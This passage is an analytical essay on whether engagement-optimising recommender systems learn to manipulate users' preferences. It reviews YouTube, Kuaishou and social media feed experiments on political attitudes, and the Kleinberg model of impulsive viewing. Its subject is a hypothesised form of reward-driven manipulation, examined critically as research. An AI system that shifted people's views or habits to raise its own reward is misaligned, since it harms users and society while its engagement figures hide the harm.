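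SlateQ's test is much more informative. For three weeks, Ie and colleagues gave a small share of YouTube users a ranking based on long-term engagement, while a control group kept the one based on immediate engagement. Both versions used the same network structure and input features. Users with the long-term ranking spent more time engaged per session, so optimising for long-term engagement did increase engagement on YouTube in 2019.

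The system may have gained by changing people, but it could also have gained in other ways. The team's examples of what planning can achieve are probing a user's interests and improving satisfaction. In one of their simulations, the long-horizon methods also recommended better material. The average quality score was −0.51 for the myopic recommender and −0.39 for the best of the others, where higher is better.

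*RecoMind* reports far larger gains in watch time, but the system it beat chose the videos people were most likely to save. That system ignored watch time, so it was easy to beat on that measure. Lasting tastes are also unlikely to change much within a single session, so the extra viewing probably has a simpler cause, such as a better order of videos.

Two of the live tests show a pattern that would fit Russell's account. Facebook's new notification system performed about as well as the old one at first, then pulled ahead as it retrained each day on its own data. Kuaishou's advantage grew for about 100 days before levelling off. Both teams attribute the growth to the algorithm improving, but users slowly forming a habit would produce a similar curve, and total activity alone cannot show which explanation is right.

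### Noise and easier gains

Zach Freitas-Groff, who started the forum thread, expected any gain from changing users to be indistinguishable from noise and far smaller than the gain from matching their existing tastes.

Kuaishou's engineers had to work around noise in the data on return visits, since whether someone reopens an app tomorrow depends on the day of the week, the news and much else. Cai and colleagues write that it is hard to assign credit for a return visit to any one video. They therefore divided the actual time before each return by a predicted time, to remove some of the variation, and trained separate learners for very active and less active users.

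But noise that hides an effect in one person averages out over millions of users. Cai and colleagues say that a 0.01% improvement in retention is statistically significant on a platform of this size. A policy that changed many people very slightly could therefore produce a detectable gain, so this part of the objection is weak for the largest services.

Kuaishou's way around the noise also limits what its learner can do. The learner sets only eight weights, so it cannot pick out a particular conspiracy video for a particular person. It could learn that weighting comments more heavily brings some users back sooner. If arguments in the comments made those users more combative over time, that change could increase the learner's reward, but the learner would have only very coarse control over it.

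Freitas-Groff's other point, about present tastes, has held up better. At YouTube, a technical correction that left the time horizon unchanged raised watch time by 0.85%. At Kuaishou, optimising for return visits for more than three months raised daily users by 0.2%. These figures measure different things and can't be compared directly, but neither is evidence that changing users offered large gains in engagement that engineers had overlooked.

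A small gain can still matter, since 0.2% of 300 million daily users is 600,000 people. The gain to the company is also a poor guide to how much a person has changed. A feed could make someone considerably more hostile to their neighbours and earn only a few extra clicks from it.

### Systems trained in advance

LeCun's more basic objection, in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, was that essentially no current AI system is autonomous. He argued that people train a system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carries out its task "with no regards to the objective", so it cannot spontaneously depart from what it learned. He wrote that machines that devise new strategies existed in games and simple simulations, but that they learned far too inefficiently for the real world.

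Much of this description is accurate, and it still fits some new systems. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender trained only on records of what an earlier system showed and how people responded, with no experiments on users during training.

However, a system can learn to change its users without planning to or detecting that they changed, if its records include people who changed and then clicked more. Suppose a system has identical data on two groups of users on Monday. It shows one group a video about a political feud and the other a video of a concert. Over the next week, the first group averages 31 clicks per person and the second averages 30. If the system learns from the week's total clicks, it will give the feud video a higher value and show feuds to more people like them.

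The same record would appear if nobody had changed. The channel with the feud might have more videos, or the first group might already have cared more about politics in some way the system couldn't detect. The learner would raise the feud's value in all these cases.

When a system is retrained often, "in advance" can also mean only a short time before use. By October 2019, when LeCun wrote, engineers at his company had described a notification system that was retrained daily on users' responses to its notifications. Chen and colleagues trained YouTube's system continuously on new events, with a lag of under 24 hours. Although each version is fixed while it runs, successive versions can adapt to the system's effects on users.

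LeCun has a stronger case against elaborate strategies. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender first showed partisans articles from the opposing side and collected the clicks later. This strategy works only if the later steps follow the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues' method corrects for differences between the old and new systems only at the current choice. It credits a video with what happened afterwards under the old system's recommendations, so it will tend to miss a first step that helps only when a new second step follows it. SlateQ's live version had a similar limit because it estimated each video's value by assuming that later recommendations would stay much the same. Repeated retraining can relax that assumption only gradually.

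The 2026 session-level method corrects for differences between the old and new systems over several steps. If the new system is twice as likely as the old one to make each of three successive choices, a recorded sequence of those choices gets eight times the weight. This makes it easier to learn coordinated sequences from old records, at least within a session.

In the same 2019 debate, Russell advised against using reinforcement learning with a fixed objective in systems that deal with people, because the learner "will learn how to manipulate" them. "Will" is too strong, because the published systems show only that companies train on delayed rewards and retrain on the results. They do not show that changing users increased the reward, and unless it did, training would not teach a system to change them.

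### Choosing the version that keeps people

A myopic model retrained on data from users whose tastes have changed will adapt to the new tastes, but its training does not reward it for causing the change. A company that launches whichever version keeps people coming back can select for models that change users, much as population-based training did in experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

Platforms choose recommender systems by testing their effect on engagement over days or weeks. *PIT* (2026) reports a 24-day test at Kuaishou in which the main measures were time in the app and a seven-day retention measure. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports a seven-day test at Kwai Brazil, in which time per device rose by 0.37% and the number of users still active after a week rose by 0.19%. Collis writes in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands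 of tests every day and exclude a group of users from all of them to measure the cumulative effect.

The best evidence that such choices can depend on changes in users comes from Google's search advertisements. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe their work on "ads blindness" and "sightedness", changes in people's own tendency to click on advertisements. Their paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that the quality of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked drove these changes. The team built a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term measures, for Google to use when deciding what to launch.

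Google measured how its advertisements changed users' later clicking and chose its policies accordingly. Studies of this kind led it to halve the number of search advertisements it showed on mobile devices. The incentive that Russell fears therefore worked in users' favour, because poor advertisements had led people to ignore all advertisements. People at Google made this choice openly, knowing its effect on users. Users also learned whether advertisements were worth a look, which is closer to gaining information than to acquiring a new desire.

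Hohnhold and colleagues think their methods could also measure changes in how often people visit a website. But for feeds, it remains only a possibility that versions have been selected because they changed people's tastes. A test of one to four weeks will miss slow changes, and most versions differ in ways unrelated to anyone's politics. Still, with thousands of tests a day, a small bias has many chances to accumulate.

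### Change as a by-product

Some critics of Russell accept that feeds change people but deny that any system has optimised for it. The myopic cases in the two-state model and in the work of Jiang and colleagues show that a system can change people without optimising for it, and this explanation requires much less than Russell's does.

If a system has learned to increase engagement by changing its users, it will favour a new format that changes them so that they engage more later, even if the format gets fewer clicks at first. A myopic system that changes users only as a by-product will drop that format because it ranks only by immediate response.

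In a conference talk about the REINFORCE system, Minmin Chen, the lead author of the YouTube paper, said that YouTube could "lead the users towards a different state" instead of recommending what was familiar. Her remark, which the *New Statesman* repeated from a 2019 *New York Times* feature, is often read as an admission of deliberately changing users.

In reinforcement learning, "state" is the technical term for the system's description of the user, and it changes whenever someone watches a video. Leading a jazz listener to a first folk song changes their state. The remark does confirm that the designers wanted to broaden what people watched and expected this to increase viewing. This influence was deliberate, but it could consist entirely of helping people discover things they were already inclined to like. Broader viewing also suggests wider tastes, whereas Russell predicts narrower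 and more predictable ones.

The feature followed Caleb Cain, a young man who had been drawn towards the far right and later denounced it. According to the copy in the AI Incident Database, he gave the reporter a log of more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches. A log like this records what he watched and in what order, but it can't show what he would have watched under a different ranking, or whether the system had learned to favour certain videos because of their effect on people like him.

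### An experiment that could settle it

A platform could test the preference-change claim directly by measuring the tastes of a large group of users, then assigning them at random to a myopic or a long-horizon feed. Both feeds would use the same network, inputs, candidate videos and kind of reward. After several months, the platform would show everyone the same selection of videos for a week or two and compare what the two groups clicked. It would also ask users what they wanted to see and what they thought about the subjects involved.

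Both groups need to be shown the same selection of videos because people click differently when they see different things. If the long-horizon group still clicked differently on identical videos, the feed would have changed something in the users. The researchers could tell both groups about the same channels before the final measurement to separate new tastes from new information. Repeating the measurement some months later would show whether the change lasted.

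A difference in tastes between the groups would not prove that the system had learned to exploit it. To test this, the platform would need a third group with a long-horizon feed. Its training would calculate later rewards as though users' tastes had stayed the same, as in the method of Farquhar and colleagues. If this feed behaved like the ordinary long-horizon one, the change in users would be a by-product. If the ordinary feed chose different videos and gained more engagement because those videos changed users, Russell would be right about that system. If tastes were the same in all three groups but the long-horizon feeds still gained more engagement, the gain would have come from something other than changed tastes, as Freitas-Groff expected.

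Ie and colleagues came closest to testing whether a deployed recommender had learned to change its users. In their SlateQ experiment, they compared a long-horizon feed with a myopic one on real users, holding the network and its inputs fixed, but they reported only engagement over three weeks. Hohnhold and colleagues measured lasting changes in users' behaviour, but they studied advertisements. Cai and colleagues ran their comparison for more than 100 days and reported return visits and daily use, but no measure of what people had come to want. A platform that already keeps groups of users apart for months could measure this by showing every group the same videos at the end and comparing their responses.

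## What experiments show about feeds and people's views

Russell's most serious warnings concern politics, and researchers have run large experiments on how feeds affect political views. These experiments test his premises that what people see in a feed changes what they want and that the result harms users and society. Opinions about a party or a policy affect which futures a person would choose, so changes in them are reasonable evidence for the first premise, even though such opinions are not quite preferences in Russell's sense.

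Most of the experiments measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Researchers ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Some experiments also measure opinions on particular issues, such as gun control, which can change while feelings about the parties stay the same. Researchers compare outcomes on different scales by expressing them in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

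### Switching the ranking off and on

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports an experiment that Guess, Malhotra and colleagues ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. For about three months, they gave some consenting users a feed with the newest posts first, while others kept the ranked feed. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. But their political attitudes, including their feelings about the parties, did not measurably change.

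Two other experiments from the same project also left attitudes unchanged, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Guess. One reduced posts from like-minded sources, and the other removed reshared posts. Garcia's (2023) *Nature* commentary, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the results show the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarisation.

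Critics later argued that emergency changes Meta made to its ranking around the election had made the ranked feed unusually clean during the experiment. The comparison between the two groups is still fair, because people were assigned to feeds at random, but it involves an emergency version of the ranked feed. If the usual version does more harm, moving people off it might have helped them in a way this experiment could not detect.

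The project also tested only what happens when people lose a ranked feed they have already been using. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested what happens when people gain one. They recruited active American users of X in the summer of 2023, when the site let people choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed before the study, so those of them assigned to the ranked feed were switching to it.

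The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who started with the same feed and kept it.

| Outcome | Switched to the ranked feed | Switched to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
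| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences for people who switched to the ranked feed are statistically significant, but none are for people who switched away from it. A small sample does not explain the second result, because three times as many people took part in that test. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching to the ranked feed moved people's views 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Neither switch affected affective polarisation or which party people said they supported.

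Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in whom people follow. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, whom some chose to follow. The researchers found that posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had spent the study on the ranked feed than in those of people who had never switched. People who turn the ranking off after months of use still follow the accounts it led them to, so their views may stay the same. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on Facebook and Instagram.

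People who had chosen a chronological feed might also react differently to a ranked one. They were slightly older than the others, more of them had been to college, and they used X more for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

The experiment is good evidence that a feed can change opinions, but not in the way Russell describes. He expects feeds to make people more extreme, whereas on X, Republicans and independents moved to the right and Democrats' views hardly moved. The effect on views of the Trump investigations was largest for the less common opinions, which the researchers take as a sign that it was concentrated among Trump's more loyal supporters. That would fit Russell's account, but the study was too small to test differences between groups reliably. *Algorithm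 on X effects political views in the USA*, published by a co-author's university, the University of St.Gallen, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift quickly while political identities take much longer. If so, seven weeks would have been too short to see people become more partisan.

It is also unclear whether the pursuit of engagement caused the shift. The ranked feed favoured popular material, with an average of 13,212 likes per post against 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the ranked feed and 27% in the chronological one, while political activists supplied 27% and 22%. The conservative share of posts was 17.1% in the ranked feed, up from 14.6% in the chronological one, while the liberal share was only slightly higher, at 33.0% against 32.0%. Conservative posts may have been more engaging, or X may have favoured them for other reasons.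 Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, but also that an earlier study found Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company.

One way to separate these explanations is to estimate what a feed driven only by engagement would show. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports that TikTok showed automated accounts a Republican skew. The study compared the recommendations those accounts received with a mix predicted from each video's views, likes, comments and shares, and from the popularity of its channel. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* reports the opposite lean from an audit with 360 automated accounts, so engagement is unlikely to favour one party on every platform.

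### Changing what the ranking favours

Switching from a ranked to a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook in 2020, the switch showed people more untrustworthy posts but fewer uncivil ones, and the effects of these two changes on attitudes may have cancelled out. Two later experiments kept the ranked feed but changed how it treated particular kinds of posts. The researchers did not need the platforms' permission because participants installed a browser extension that rearranged the posts before they appeared on screen.

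*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and distrust of other people, and classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

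After three days of normal use, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds for a week and added more of them to others' feeds. People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a comparison group, while those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. During the week, seeing fewer hostile posts reduced anger by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4, and seeing more raised both by similar amounts. These emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

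Feelings towards the other party changed by about the same amount in the two tests, although the extension moved about 85 posts a day down the average feed in one and added only 11 in the other. The added posts all agreed with the reader's own politics, which may have strengthened their effect. But both estimates are imprecise. The true gain in warmth could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, and the true loss anything from 0.2 to 4.8. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably were not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

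A larger and longer experiment followed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. They chose three of their methods through a competition among researchers and two themselves. Each participant either kept the platforms' usual ranking or received one of these five alternatives on all three sites:

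- more prominence for posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- the same, with less prominence for insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage;
- political posts that defy stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, in place of some of the usual ones;
- political posts that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to value, in place of the usual ones;
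- extra news on subjects that interest the user, from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

Across the five alternatives, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move someone in the middle of the population by about one percentile. On the thermometer, the gap between feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The version with extra news and the version that also demoted insults and outrage each reduced polarisation by a little over 0.04 standard deviations. The estimated effects of the other three were also reductions, but were too small to distinguish from chance.

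The team had named ten main outcomes in advance, and the effect on polarisation was only just significant at the 5% level. If no treatment had any effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one of the ten would reach that level about 40% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence on its own, but it is more convincing alongside Piccardi and colleagues' result and an older experiment, in which asking people to subscribe to news outlets from the other side narrowed the gap by about one degree.

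These experiments support the proxy claim because people were slightly more hostile to the other party under the platforms' usual ranking than under alternatives the platforms could have used. But the proxy claim explains this only if feeds contain so many hostile posts because platforms pursue engagement, and the evidence for that is mixed. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment in which toxic content increased engagement. Both findings could be right, since a post can be rude or antidemocratic without being both. Facebook's internal research on divisive posts fits the field experiment better.

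Reducing hostility did not always reduce the time people spent on a platform. Under the alternative rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. X's usual ranking was therefore not maximising the time these people spent there, and X could have reduced hostility a little without losing any of it. This supports LeCun's argument that platforms can correct a bad objective. It also suggests that some of the harm came from poor engineering rather than a conflict between profit and the public good.

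Harm is harder to establish. Scholars disagree about whether affective polarisation weakens support for democracy or encourages violence. Stray and colleagues found that general trust in other people was 1.7 points out of 100 higher under the new rankings, but they found no change in support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side or well-being. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The 1.5-degree change in affective polarisation equals about two and a half years of its average rise in the United States since around the 1980s, but it is far smaller than the collapse of the social contract that Russell describes.

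### YouTube's recommendations and the viewer's choices

Critics have accused YouTube's recommendations of radicalising people. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in 2018 that they seem to constantly "up the stakes", leading viewers from mild videos to extreme ones. Researchers call this a rabbit hole, as distinct from a filter bubble, in which recommendations match a person's existing views but do not become more extreme.

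Early audits were poor tests of either idea. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* points out that most started from a chosen video and followed links from it, ignoring how YouTube adapts to each user. Audits that use real viewing histories don't separate the effect of the recommendations from the viewer's own choices.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to separate the recommender's effect from users' own choices in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). They had several bots, or automated accounts, watch the same videos in the same order as a real person, so that YouTube had the same viewing history for each. One bot then kept watching what the person had watched, while the others chose among the recommendations by fixed rules. The difference between what the first bot and the others watched measures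 the effect of the person's own choices. If 60% of the first bot's videos were partisan, for example, and 45% of the other bots' videos were, the person's choices would account for the extra 15 points.

On average, bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material than the real users they were compared with, and the gap was larger for heavy consumers of such material. When bots switched to moderate videos, YouTube soon stopped recommending extreme ones. Manoel Ribeiro, one of the researchers, concluded that people who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, *Reason*).

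This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube was pushing reluctant viewers towards extremism at the time of the study, but much weaker evidence against the preference-change claim. The method treats a person's choices as independent of the algorithm, so if years of recommendations had already given someone a taste for extreme videos, it would attribute that taste to the person. Bots also have no opinions that recommendations could change. YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, so later audits provide little evidence about whether the earlier version radicalised people.

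In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured opinions in four experiments, with 8,883 people in total, on a copy of YouTube they built using real videos and recommendations. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from lists of four. For some people, each list had two videos that agreed with the one they had just watched and two that disagreed, while for others three agreed and one disagreed.

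People who received the slanted lists watched more one-sided videos, but their opinions hardly changed. Among people who already leaned left or right, the only significant effect was a shift of 0.03 among conservatives in one of the minimum-wage experiments, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The fourth experiment tested for a rabbit-hole effect by showing people a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. It also did not find the substantial changes in opinion that the theory predicts.

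Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, which is short compared with years of viewing but long for an experiment on persuasion. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of such experiments in one journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. In their own study, what participants watched did affect their opinions. Moderates who started with a conservative video ended up with different opinions from those who started with a liberal one, and the difference was two or three times the smallest effect the study could reliably detect. But showing three recommendations out of four from one side, instead of two, added little.

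The results also do not rule out effects large enough to matter. In the gun-control experiment, the margin of error for conservatives reached 0.04 on the same scale. Liu and colleagues calculate that an effect that large would equal 16% of people moving one step along a five-point scale on every question. Such a change after 23 minutes would be considerable if it lasted and further viewing added to it, but the researchers tested neither possibility.

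### What experiments on individuals can miss

An effect that builds over years will be small after a few weeks, but the evidence so far does not suggest that effects grow steadily with exposure. Six months of changed feeds in Stray and colleagues' experiment produced no larger effect than one week in Piccardi and colleagues'. The treatments differed, and Stray's team could change feeds only on desktop computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones. Even so, multiplying a one-week effect by 52 probably overstates the effect of a year.

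Removing a ranked feed might also do less than introducing one because people may keep following the accounts it led them to. Gauthier and colleagues point out that experiments in which people quit a platform have had political effects. Leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced polarisation, for instance, whereas switching to a chronological feed in 2020 did not. People who quit no longer see the accounts that the ranking led them to, but they also lose everything else on the platform, so these experiments cannot show how much of the effect comes from those accounts.

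Averages can hide large effects on a few people. If a feed made 1% of its users 50 degrees colder towards the other party and left everyone else unchanged, the average would fall by half a degree, too little for any of these experiments to detect reliably. Yet 1% of YouTube's roughly 247 million American users is nearly 2.5 million people. In *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, written for *Popular Science*, Paul reported a similar warning from researchers who studied extremist videos on the site, that even a low level of amplification can do damage across so many people over time. Liu and colleagues likewise say they cannot rule out effects on small, vulnerable groups.

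Experiments on individual users also miss changes in what publishers and political parties post, like those that followed Facebook's 2018 ranking formula. Even a chronological feed contains posts written for the ranked one, so switching users' feeds cannot show what politicians and journalists would have written if no platform had rewarded them for starting arguments.

People also influence one another. Suppose that engagement ranking makes everyone four degrees colder towards the other party. One degree comes from each person's own feed, and three come from friends, journalists and politicians who have been affected by their own feeds. An experiment that gives 10,000 people a better feed would measure a one-degree effect, because the people around them would still have the old feeds. Giving everyone the better feed could eventually produce a four-degree change.

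Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to work better when used across a whole platform. They cite experiments in which people who had become less polarised went on to like and share less polarising content, which would also improve other people's feeds. Their own experiment could not measure such effects, and using the rankings across a platform could also reduce the benefit. If a platform rewarded posts that sound compassionate, partisans might learn to attack opponents in compassionate language.

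A platform could learn more by changing the feeds of everybody in some cities and nobody in others. This would capture much of the influence that friends and local politicians have on each other. It would still miss changes in national politics, because a presidential candidate addresses both groups of cities at once.

These limits are reasons for uncertainty, but they do not show that a large hidden effect exists, and the experiments rule out some versions of Russell's argument. He said in 2022 that hundreds of nudges a day would move a person "a long way". Participants in these experiments saw substantially different feeds for up to six months, and on average their feelings about the parties moved by a degree or two at most, except that the change was slightly larger when researchers added or removed hostile posts on X. If feeds have changed politics as much as he fears, they have probably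 done it slowly, through a small number of people, or by changing what everyone posts.

### Whether extreme users are more predictable

Evidence that feeds change opinions supports only one part of the preference-change claim. The claim also requires that users click more after their opinions change. Russell thinks they do, because people with more extreme views are more predictable. None of the experiments described here measured whether a feed made its users more predictable, or whether users with more extreme views were more predictable to begin with.

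Some results from Liu and colleagues bear on the question indirectly. The researchers sorted people by their views on the issue and recorded which videos they chose. Strong opinions poorly predicted the next choice. Liberals and conservatives picked videos from their own side only 4 to 5 percentage points more often than they would have by choosing at random. When half the recommendations came from each side, predicting that viewers would choose their own side would have been right only about 55% of the time.

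This is still weak evidence against Russell, for two reasons. Participants often could not tell a video's politics from its thumbnail and title, and misjudging it would make their choices look less predictable than their tastes were. Liu's team also counted the most liberal third and the most conservative third of participants as having strong views, though most of these people were far from extreme.

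Real extremists may be much easier to predict, though their habit of returning to favourite sources may explain this better than the extremity of their views. Liu and colleagues describe a study that combined a national survey with browsing records and found that people who watched extreme channels on YouTube tended to subscribe to them. A subscriber's next click is easy to guess, whether the channel is extreme or about cookery.

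Piccardi and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing whether hostile users are worth more to a platform. A week of extra hostile posts made people colder towards the other party, but it did not measurably change how often they visited X, how long they stayed or how much they posted. They reposted 1.07% of posts, about twice the comparison group's 0.52%, but the difference was not statistically significant. It could also have come from the added posts themselves rather than from any change in the people who read them.

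The experiment on X has the same problem. When people switched to the ranked feed, their engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations and their opinions changed. But the ranked feed contained far more popular posts, which would have increased engagement even if nobody's opinions had changed, and the researchers did not test both groups on the same posts afterwards.

Stray and colleagues have data that could test Russell's idea about predictability. They recorded 196 million posts and comments that their participants saw and 84 million likes, shares and other responses. Researchers could train a model to forecast each person's responses, then check whether its forecasts were more accurate for people with stronger partisan feelings. They would need to compare people who respond to posts equally often. They could also check whether forecasts improved more over the six months for people who kept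 the usual ranking than for people given alternative rankings, using only posts that appeared in both groups' feeds. A greater improvement would be evidence that engagement ranking makes people more predictable, though not that any system had learned to make them so to increase its reward.

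## Whether feeds give people what they want

Platforms reply to Russell that a feed finds what each person already wants, so high engagement is a sign that it is working. This reply does not depend on which measure the platforms maximise. If it is right, the proxy claim fails for users, though feeds might still harm other people.

### The industry's case

Facebook made the argument briefly in 2020, in its rebuttal of the documentary *The Social Dilemma*. It said it used algorithms to show people what is relevant to them, much as dating apps, Amazon and Uber do. It also said Netflix would use an algorithm to decide who should watch the film. It added that the overwhelming majority of what people saw on Facebook was everyday material from friends and family.

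Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Facebook's head of global affairs, published a much longer defence, *You and the Algorithm*, in 2021. He objects that critics portray people as "powerless victims, robbed of their free will". The essay, which SmartCompany republished, compares a feed to a dinner that a couple make together. One partner buys only food they would be happy to eat, and the other decides what to cook. In the same way, users choose their friends, pages and groups, and Facebook puts the resulting posts in order. Clegg argues that someone has to order them because the average person could see thousands of posts at any time, and he asks readers to imagine Netflix listing its whole catalogue alphabetically.

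Clegg also argued that Facebook had no commercial motive to promote polarising posts. The company depends on advertising, and advertisers dislike appearing next to hateful posts, as several well-known brands showed when they boycotted the site in the summer of 2020. In an interview for Platformer's *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation*, he said the company wanted people to be using its products in 10 or 20 years, so it had no reason to give them a "sugar rush" of polarising posts that might hold them for another 10 or 20 minutes. He had not changed his mind by September 2025, when he drew on his new book, *How to Save the Internet*, at an Intelligence Squared event to argue that the charges against social media algorithms are overblown.

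The reply needs four premises:

- What people do on a feed expresses what they want.
- The controls work, and people use them.
- Anyone who dislikes the feed can leave.
- A feed that gives each person what they want is good enough.

Clegg concedes part of the last premise. He writes that choices people make freely can lead to collective harms, and that medical advice will never be as engaging as celebrity gossip. That is why Facebook put official information about Covid-19 at the top of people's feeds instead of leaving its placement to the ranking. But if health advice can matter to people more than its engagement suggests, the same could be true of other posts.

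### What "want" means

A person's revealed preference is what an observer infers they want, based on their behaviour. Their stated preference is what they say they want when asked. Their considered preference is what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought it over.

Suppose a man watches forty minutes of strangers arguing in car parks. His revealed preference is for more of the same. The next morning, he says he would rather not see any more of it. On reflection, he might decide that ten minutes is a harmless way to unwind and forty is a waste of an evening. Only the first of these preferences is easy for a platform to record, and nobody can observe the last one directly. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a review of psychological research, recommends getting closer to it by asking people what they want in advance and in general terms, instead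 of measuring what they do while scrolling thoughtlessly. It cites early evidence that most Americans, across political groups, would opt for more accurate, nuanced and friendly content.

The industry's reply conflates two kinds of preference. Clegg writes that a feed is "shaped heavily by your choices and actions", and the shopping analogy explains the choices well, since people usually decide to follow a cousin or join a gardening group. But slowing down to look at a car crash is hardly a decision, and the ranking system learns from that too. For the analogy to fit, the cook would have to plan tomorrow's dinner by how quickly each dish disappeared tonight. The cook would also have to add some ingredients that nobody bought, since feeds such as X's include many posts from accounts the user does not follow.

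Clegg says that Facebook surveys people about which posts are worth their time and uses the answers in ranking. Using these stated preferences supports his case, although such surveys reach only a small fraction of users.

### The impulsive self and the planning self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of people who do things they don't want to do. They start with a guest at a party who finishes a bowl of crisps. The host kindly refills it, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The platform in their model is like this host. It tries only to make users happy, with no advertisers to please, but it can measure only how long users stay.

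Each user has two selves. The planning self decides whether to open the app and judges what the posts are worth. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. A visit then works as follows:

- Each item is worth v on average to the planning self, while the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere.
- After each item, the planning self wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
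- With probability p, the latest item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without deciding anything. Kleinberg and his colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

The average visit has a part that the user wants, followed by an overrun:

items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the planning self foresees this and does not open the app. In an example with v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the platform changes only how moreish its content is.

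| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Engagement rises by half while the value of the visit falls from 5 to zero. A platform that chose content to maximise the length of visits would settle on 15 items, where the user is only just willing to visit. Any more and the user would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

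Visits can also get longer because the platform has improved its content. Suppose v rises to 1.52 and q to 0.92, with p still at 0. Visits now average 12.5 items and are worth 6.5 to the user. The original content with p at about 0.71 would also produce visits averaging 12.5 items, but they would be worth only 2.5. In both cases the platform sees a rise from 10 to 12.5, so it cannot tell from the length of visits which change has happened.

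Temptation isn't always bad, because the most tempting posts may also be the most enjoyable. Suppose v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The user then does best when p is 0.5, where a visit lasts 11 items and is worth 6, more than it would be with no temptation. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.9, where the user sees between 18 and 19 items and gains nothing. Banning everything tempting or maximising engagement would therefore leave this user worse off than setting p at 0.5.

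One result of the model supports Clegg. Because the planning self foresees the overrun, nobody opens the app unless they expect to gain from it overall. Maximising engagement wastes most of the good the platform could do, but regular users are still no worse off than if they stayed away. This conclusion depends on people knowing their own weaknesses.

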